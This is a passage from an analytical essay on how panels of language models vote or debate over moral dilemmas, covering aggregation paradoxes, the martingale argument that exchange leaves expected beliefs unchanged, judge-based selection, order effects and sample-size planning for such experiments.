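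Christian List and Philip Pettit (2002) proved in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* that when questions are logically connected in this way, no voting method can meet all four of these conditions: it works for any consistent views the members hold, it gives every member equal influence, it treats every question alike, and it always produces a complete and consistent set of answers. Replacing majority voting with another method that treats all the questions alike would therefore not solve the problem.

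A panel that weighs duties has to choose whether to vote on the duties or on the verdict. If it votes on the duties, it can publish reasons that lead to its verdict, but most of its members may reject that verdict. Most members will accept the result of a vote on the verdict, but the majority's scores for the duties may support the opposite result. In the example, a panel that voted on the verdict would tell Ruth to stop, even though the majority's scores support driving on.

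Suppose there is a right answer about whether each duty is strong, and each model gets it right 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others. If both the promise and the friend's need really are strong, Ruth should drive on. Voting on the duties then gives the right verdict about 80 per cent of the time, against 70 per cent for voting on the verdicts, because a single model has to be right about both duties to reach the right verdict. If only one of them is strong, Ruth should stop, and voting on the verdicts does slightly better, with 93 per cent against 91. But some of those correct votes come from models that misjudged both duties. Copies of one model are unlikely to make independent mistakes, so the real advantage of either vote could be much smaller.

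The panel could instead average the scores for each duty, but one model with extreme scores could then outweigh the other two. In the example, the average total for driving on is about 4.7, so the panel would tell Ruth to stop, as the majority does. If model A had given the promise a score of 9, the average total would be about 6.7 and the panel would tell Ruth to drive on, even though B and C had not changed their scores.

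Discussion could make the models' scores converge before they vote. If B persuades A that the friend's need is weak, both models will vote that Ruth should stop. But A may instead adopt B's verdict out of conformity and then adjust its scores to match. To detect this, researchers would need each model's scores and verdict from before and after the discussion.

The choice of vote also depends on how far the scores can be trusted. Voting on the duties makes sense if the models use the scores to reach their verdicts. If they choose a verdict first and fill in the scores afterwards, the scores add little information, and voting on the verdicts is simpler. Either way, the panel should choose its method before seeing the scores, because in a case like this one, choosing the method afterwards would amount to deciding what Ruth should do.

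## How the design of the experiment changes the result

A panel can vote without discussing the case, so researchers need to find out what discussion adds. Most experiments on moral cases cannot show this, because they compare a panel with a single model and change several other things at once. Keshmirian and colleagues, for instance, gave their groups several rounds and asked them to reach a consensus, but did neither for models working alone.

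The table below lists seven design choices. For two of them, the evidence comes from questions with known answers, because the moral experiments did not make those comparisons. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared open exchange with a plain vote on tasks such as arithmetic and medical questions. *L-MAD* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) varied the number of rounds on questions about Japanese civil law.

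| Design choice | Conditions compared | Direction of the effect | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed goal | Convince the opponent, or find the correct verdict (*Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*) | Models told to convince revise less and fail to agree more often | Nothing, but each set-up ran only once |
| Speaking order | Answer second, or at the same time (same paper) | GPT-4.1 and Gemini agree more when second, while Claude agrees less with GPT-4.1 | How much a model reads before its first verdict |
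| Answer options | Vote yes or no, or accept with changes (Cooper and Velásquez) | Full consensus rises from 0 to 95% | The moderator also rewrote the proposal |
| Panel make-up | Identical copies, different models, or models of unequal size (Keshmirian and colleagues) | Identical copies show the utilitarian boost, different models reverse it, and unequal sizes strengthen it | Which models took part |
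| Stopping rule | More rounds, or fewer (Nguyen and colleagues) | Accuracy falls with more rounds | How much text each model reads |
| Yardstick | Agreement within the panel, or resemblance to people (Todorov and colleagues) | The same discussions end in agreement 95% of the time but move slightly away from human choices | Nothing |
| Comparison condition | One answer, or a vote on five separate answers (Choi and colleagues) | Exchange gains 1.7 points over one answer and loses 3.1 to the vote | The number of answers behind each result |

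The evidence is clearest for the effect of the goal given to the models, because the researchers changed a few sentences and kept the models and disputes the same. The evidence for the effect of answer options, from Cooper and Velásquez's agents and Radharapu and colleagues' judges, is weaker because the task changed along with the options.

The moral experiments also differed in when discussion stopped. Models discussing an everyday dispute stopped as soon as they agreed, while those discussing a sacrifice stopped only after six rounds. Stopping at agreement would have produced a lower rating in the discussion about the two children.

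### What should a panel have to beat?

When researchers compare a panel with one answer from one model, they can't separate the effect of the models reading each other's answers from the effect of having several answers. A vote among separate answers often beats a single answer even when the models don't talk. To isolate the effect of the exchange, researchers need to compare the panel with one of the same size that votes without talking.

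Choi and colleagues ran this comparison with five copies of a small model on seven sets of 100 to 300 questions. With Qwen2.5-7B, a single copy averaged 72.1 per cent accuracy, the best form of debate 73.8 and the plain vote 76.9. With Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 62.0, 69.9 and 72.4, in the same order.

Much of the vote's lead over exchange comes from arithmetic. With Qwen, the vote got 99 of 100 sums right, compared with 76 after two rounds of exchange. On the other six tasks, exchange averaged 73.4 per cent and the vote 73.2. With Llama, the vote still led on those six tasks, by 69.7 per cent to 67.4. The safer conclusion is that exchange added little to a vote on these tasks, rather than that it did harm.

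In the task nearest to moral judgement, the models had to pick which of two chatbot replies a person had rated as more helpful or less harmful. Both models scored close to 50 per cent, about what guessing would give, whether they voted or talked. Voting improves accuracy only when individual answers are already right more often than wrong, and here they barely were.

### Why talking may leave beliefs where they were

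Choi and colleagues explain their results by treating a model's belief as a set of weights, one for each possible answer. The model gives each answer with a probability equal to that answer's share of the total weight. When it reads the panel's answers, including its own, it adds one unit of weight to an answer each time that answer appears.

Let a be the weight on the right answer and A the total weight. If the model reads n answers and c of them are right, its new belief in the right answer is:

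(a + c) / (A + n)

In a panel of identical copies, each answer is right with probability a/A, so on average c equals na/A. Putting this into the formula gives:

(a + na/A) / (A + n) = a/A

The expected belief after the exchange is the same as the belief before it. Mathematicians call a quantity that behaves like this a martingale.

Suppose three copies face a question with two options, and each starts with a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on the wrong one. Each therefore has a 60 per cent chance of answering correctly. The first round can go in four ways:

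- No copy is right (6.4 per cent of the time), and belief in the right answer falls to 3/8.
- One copy is right (28.8 per cent), and belief falls to 4/8.
- Two copies are right (43.2 per cent), and belief rises to 5/8.
- All three are right (21.6 per cent), and belief rises to 6/8.

The average new belief, weighted by these chances, is exactly 60 per cent. An immediate vote is right whenever at least two of the three copies are right, which happens 64.8 per cent of the time. If the copies read each other's answers, answer again and then vote, the vote is right 64.2 per cent of the time. This second vote is slightly worse because a bad first round makes all three copies more likely to be wrong together. Adding voters has a much larger effect. A vote among five separate copies would be right 68 per cent of the time, and a vote among 25 would be right 85 per cent of the time.

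The result rests on these assumptions:

- There is a fixed list of possible answers, and all the models answer at the same time.
- Every answer counts equally, whatever reasons come with it.
- Each model's belief equals the average belief of the models it reads. This holds for identical copies that all read each other, but it can fail if each copy reads only some of the others.
- For voting to help, the right answer must be the one that the model is most likely to give.

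The second assumption matters most because a model that only counts answers cannot be persuaded by a good argument. The proof therefore describes what would happen if arguments were useless, but it cannot show that they are. Researchers can check whether real panels behave differently.

Some panels become less accurate as they debate. Choi and colleagues describe the average accuracy of their copies as essentially flat from round to round, but on 126 formal logic questions Qwen's fell from 49.4 per cent in the first round to 40.5 in the fifth. Chance changes on single questions should largely cancel out over 126, so debate seems to have moved the copies towards wrong answers. Other panels improve. In *When Debate Helps*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found no gain from exchange with Qwen2.5-3B, but a lasting gain over voting with the newer Qwen3-4B.

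Later papers propose ways to produce such gains. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) has models consider each other's confidence, which helps if confident models are more often right. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) trains models to criticise the answers they read, so that their criticism favours the right one. Choi and colleagues tried a simpler rule, in which a copy keeps its answer if that answer matches the last round's majority. Over five rounds, this raised Qwen's average from 70.8 to 75.2 per cent, which is still below its average with a plain vote.

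### When no verdict is known to be right

The calculation above does not depend on the answer being correct. If we replace "right" with "Ruth should stop", the same steps show that discussion leaves the expected belief in that verdict unchanged. The theory therefore predicts that, over many cases, discussion among identical copies will not favour one kind of verdict. Researchers can test this without an answer key.

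The utilitarian boost conflicts with this prediction, because groups of identical copies became more accepting of sacrifice in personal dilemmas. Something other than counting answers must have caused the shift, but it wasn't necessarily the quality of the arguments. The groups also had different instructions from the solo model, took turns to speak and gave ratings on a scale, and the theory doesn't cover any of these conditions.

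The average belief of a panel of different models can drift even if the models only count answers. Suppose a firm model has a total weight of 20, with 18 on blaming the other party, and a flexible model has a total weight of 4, with 1 on the same verdict. Their beliefs in that verdict are 90 and 25 per cent, which average 57.5. After one exchange, their expected beliefs are about 87 and 36 per cent, which average 61.4. The flexible model moves further because each answer it reads is a larger share of its total. When Gemini moved toward GPT-4.1's verdicts on the everyday disputes, GPT-4.1's firmness alone could have produced the shift.

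Voting also means something different here. If one copy tells Ruth to stop 60 per cent of the time, a majority vote of 25 copies will give that advice 85 per cent of the time. The vote usefully makes the advice more predictable, but only by returning the model's most common verdict more often. Requiring copies to keep the majority's verdict would have the same drawback, and would also impose the conformity that makes a consensus hard to interpret.

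Zhao and colleagues divide the difference between exchange and voting into three parts. Exchange can lead a panel to adopt a right answer that only a minority gave, reach a right answer that nobody gave at first, or abandon a right answer that the majority gave. In a moral case, the first and third outcomes look identical. If two of three models tell Ruth to stop and the panel ends by telling her to drive on, we can tell from the record that the minority prevailed, but not whether it was right.

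Researchers can still count how often discussion changes the verdict a vote would have given. If it rarely does, the discussion uses a lot of computing for little change. If changes are common, researchers should read those cases and look for a pattern, such as a move towards the narrator's side. For the everyday disputes, solo verdicts already exist for all three models, so a majority vote on them could serve as the baseline for the three-way exchanges.

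Zhao and colleagues' test included 60 exam questions on a subject labelled "Moral". A vote among 20 separate answers from Qwen3-4B scored 30 per cent, and ordinary exchange scored 50 per cent. The average gain from exchange was 3.2 points across all eight subjects, but only 0.8 across the other seven. The "Moral" questions had official answers, so the gain shows at most that talking helped the models find the answers the examiners wanted.

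*Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) points out that the martingale result does not apply where answers are open-ended and a judge scores their quality. The compromises that Cooper and Velásquez's moderator wrote are open-ended, so the result does not rule out that discussion improves them. That is not evidence that it does, however, and the score would still depend on the judge.

### Letting a judge pick the best draft

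Instead of discussing or voting, models can submit answers for another model to choose from. In Kaushal and Singh's *DeliberationBench* (2026), five small models each drafted answers to 270 questions with reference answers, and GPT-4o picked the best draft for each question. The researchers compared this with three more elaborate procedures. In the first, GPT-4o mini ranked the drafts without knowing which model wrote them. In the second, it scored them against several criteria. In the third, an agent defended each draft in a structured debate, and GPT-4o chose the winner.

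Picking the best draft won 82.5 per cent of the time, the debate 13.8 per cent, the ranking 3.2 per cent and the scoring 0.6 per cent. The debate used about two and a half times as much text as picking the best draft.

The measured gap is probably too large, because GPT-4o also judged which procedure had produced the better answer. It had picked the drafts in the simple method and may have favoured its own choices when judging. Of the three rival procedures, the debate did best, and it was the only one in which GPT-4o made the final choice. Claude 3.5 Haiku, the second judge, agreed with GPT-4o on 68.4 per cent of the results. Measuring accuracy against the reference answers would have avoided this problem.

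The scale of the win rates is also unclear. Kaushal and Singh describe comparisons between two answers at a time, but the four win rates add up to 100 per cent, as they would if each question had one winner out of four. If so, four equally good procedures would each win 25 per cent of the time, and the debate's 13.8 per cent would be less poor than it seems.

None of the three procedures let a model revise its draft after reading the others, so the result does not apply to open exchange. It does support a rule that experiments with a judge should also show that judge the same drafts without the debate, to see whether its choice changes. Ruth's case has no reference answer to check that choice against, so picking the best draft would mean adopting the verdict that GPT-4o judged most convincing.

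### Should the panel agree or vote after talking?

Nguyen and colleagues compared two ways of ending a discussion. Three copies of a model, each with a different expert persona, decided whether a statement followed from articles of the Japanese Civil Code. Under the consensus rule, they talked until they agreed, with a two-thirds majority as a fallback. Under the voting rule, they talked for a fixed number of rounds and then ranked the possible answers.

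Consensus did better than voting with the two larger models, scoring 88.5 per cent against 84.8 with Qwen3-30B-A3B and 88.6 against 85.2 with Qwen3-32B. Voting did better with the two smaller models, scoring 89.4 per cent against 87.2 with Qwen3-8B and 68.5 against 64.5 with Llama 3.1 8B. Nguyen and colleagues infer that capable models correct each other when they have to agree, while weaker ones adopt each other's mistakes.

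Two of the four models make this explanation doubtful. Qwen3-30B-A3B and Qwen3-8B were about equally accurate when answering alone (80.9 and 81.6 per cent), yet they did best under opposite rules. Size might matter for some other reason, but there were only 264 questions, and the differences between the rules amount to about six to eleven of them.

"Voting" here means voting after discussion, whereas in *Debate or Vote* it means voting instead of discussion. Nguyen and colleagues also tested a vote among three separate answers, and both discussion methods beat it with Qwen3-30B-A3B and Qwen3-8B. The separate answers had no expert personas, and they probably agreed most of the time because the researchers had set the models to vary very little from one answer to the next, so voting would rarely have changed the answer. These differences may explain why the result seems to contradict Choi and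 colleagues. With Qwen3-32B and Llama, neither discussion method beat a single plain answer.

More rounds of debate made Qwen3-8B less accurate, while more agents made it slightly more accurate. In one case, three copies of the model correctly agreed that a creditor holding land as security must pay the costs of managing it. In the next round, one objected that the statement included an exception the law did not mention, and the other two changed their answers to match. Ending the debate once all three agreed would have kept the right answer.

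In a moral case, such a late objection might be the best point anyone had made, and there would be no Civil Code to check it against. The more useful finding for moral panels is that the mid-range models' unanimous votes were right about 70 per cent of the time and their split votes 48 per cent. Nguyen and colleagues therefore suggest sending split cases to a human expert. A moral panel could do the same, though unanimity among copies of one model would be weak evidence that a case is easy.

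### The same reasons in a different order

Researchers can test whether a model's verdict changes for no good reason, even when nobody can check whether the verdict is right. Tennant, Henke and colleagues (2026) did this in *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs*, using 200 dilemmas, each with one reason for an act and one against. A simulated user asked for advice, and the researchers varied the order of the reasons and whether they came in one message or two. In some versions the user also gave an opinion, chatted about the weather or added a relevant fact. The researchers tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro, which are newer than the models in most of the panel experiments.

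Talk about the weather made no difference. Reversing the order of the reasons flipped the advice in 13 to 22 per cent of cases, depending on the model, usually towards the reason that came last. On average, order mattered only when the reasons arrived in separate messages. Splitting the same reasons over two messages changed the judgement in 10 to 24 per cent of cases. The user's opinion shifted the advice of GPT and both Gemini models by 2 to 6.5 per cent of the scale, but did not significantly shift Claude's.

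Some of the flips may be random. The researchers used settings that minimise random variation, but they note that these settings do not guarantee identical answers, and they ran each conversation only once. Random flips should go equally in both directions, so the lean towards the latest reason is stronger evidence than the overall flip rate.

These experiments tested single models, but they expose a flaw in many comparisons with panels. A panel's members receive reasons over several messages, while the solo model usually gets the whole case at once. This alone could explain some of the difference in their results. A better control would give a solo model the panel's arguments one message at a time, in the same order, from a single user.

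The order effect may also explain part of what looks like conformity. When one model answers after another, it has just read the other model's reasons and may lean towards them because they are recent. Changing the order of the arguments while keeping their authors the same would help distinguish the effect of recency from that of deference.

Tennant and colleagues' test also improves on a simple stability check, which a model could pass by ignoring everything. They added a relevant fact that counted against the model's first advice and expected a good model to adjust its advice. In one case, a user advised to expose a holiday resort's unethical practices replied that there was no Wi-Fi and that they were leaving in two hours. On everyday dilemmas, the models moved by up to 0.66 on a scale from −1 to 1, and Claude by up to 0.40. Nobody knows how far they should have moved, so Claude's smaller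 figure could reflect either stubbornness or sound judgement.

### How many cases are enough?

Many of these comparisons turn on a few percentage points, and small experiments cannot detect such differences reliably. Researchers usually plan for 80 per cent power, which means an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of a given size. With the usual 5 per cent significance level, the number of separate cases needed in each condition is roughly:

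n = 2 × p(1 − p) × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Here p is the rate being measured, such as the share of cases in which the panel blames the narrator, and d is the difference to be detected. For a difference of five points near 50 per cent, this gives:

n = 2 × 0.25 × 7.85 / 0.0025 ≈ 1,570

The two conditions together would need about 3,140 cases. A difference of ten points needs only a quarter as many.

Using the same cases in both conditions reduces the number, because easy and hard cases then affect both results alike. What matters is D, the share of cases on which the two conditions give different results:

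n ≈ 7.85 × D / d²

Detecting a five-point gap between a panel and a plain vote takes about 630 cases if the two differ on 20 per cent of them, and about 310 if they differ on 10 per cent. The 1,000 everyday disputes are enough for many such comparisons. With the 264 legal questions and the same 20 per cent disagreement, the smallest gap researchers could reliably detect is about 7.7 points, nearly twice the largest gap between consensus and voting.

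Running one dilemma 50 times shows how consistently a panel judges that dilemma, but not how it would judge another. Tennant and colleagues' 48,000 conversations all came from 200 dilemmas, and the 15,000 exchanges in the main experiment on everyday disputes came from 1,000 posts. An analysis that treats every conversation as a separate case will make its results look more certain than they are.
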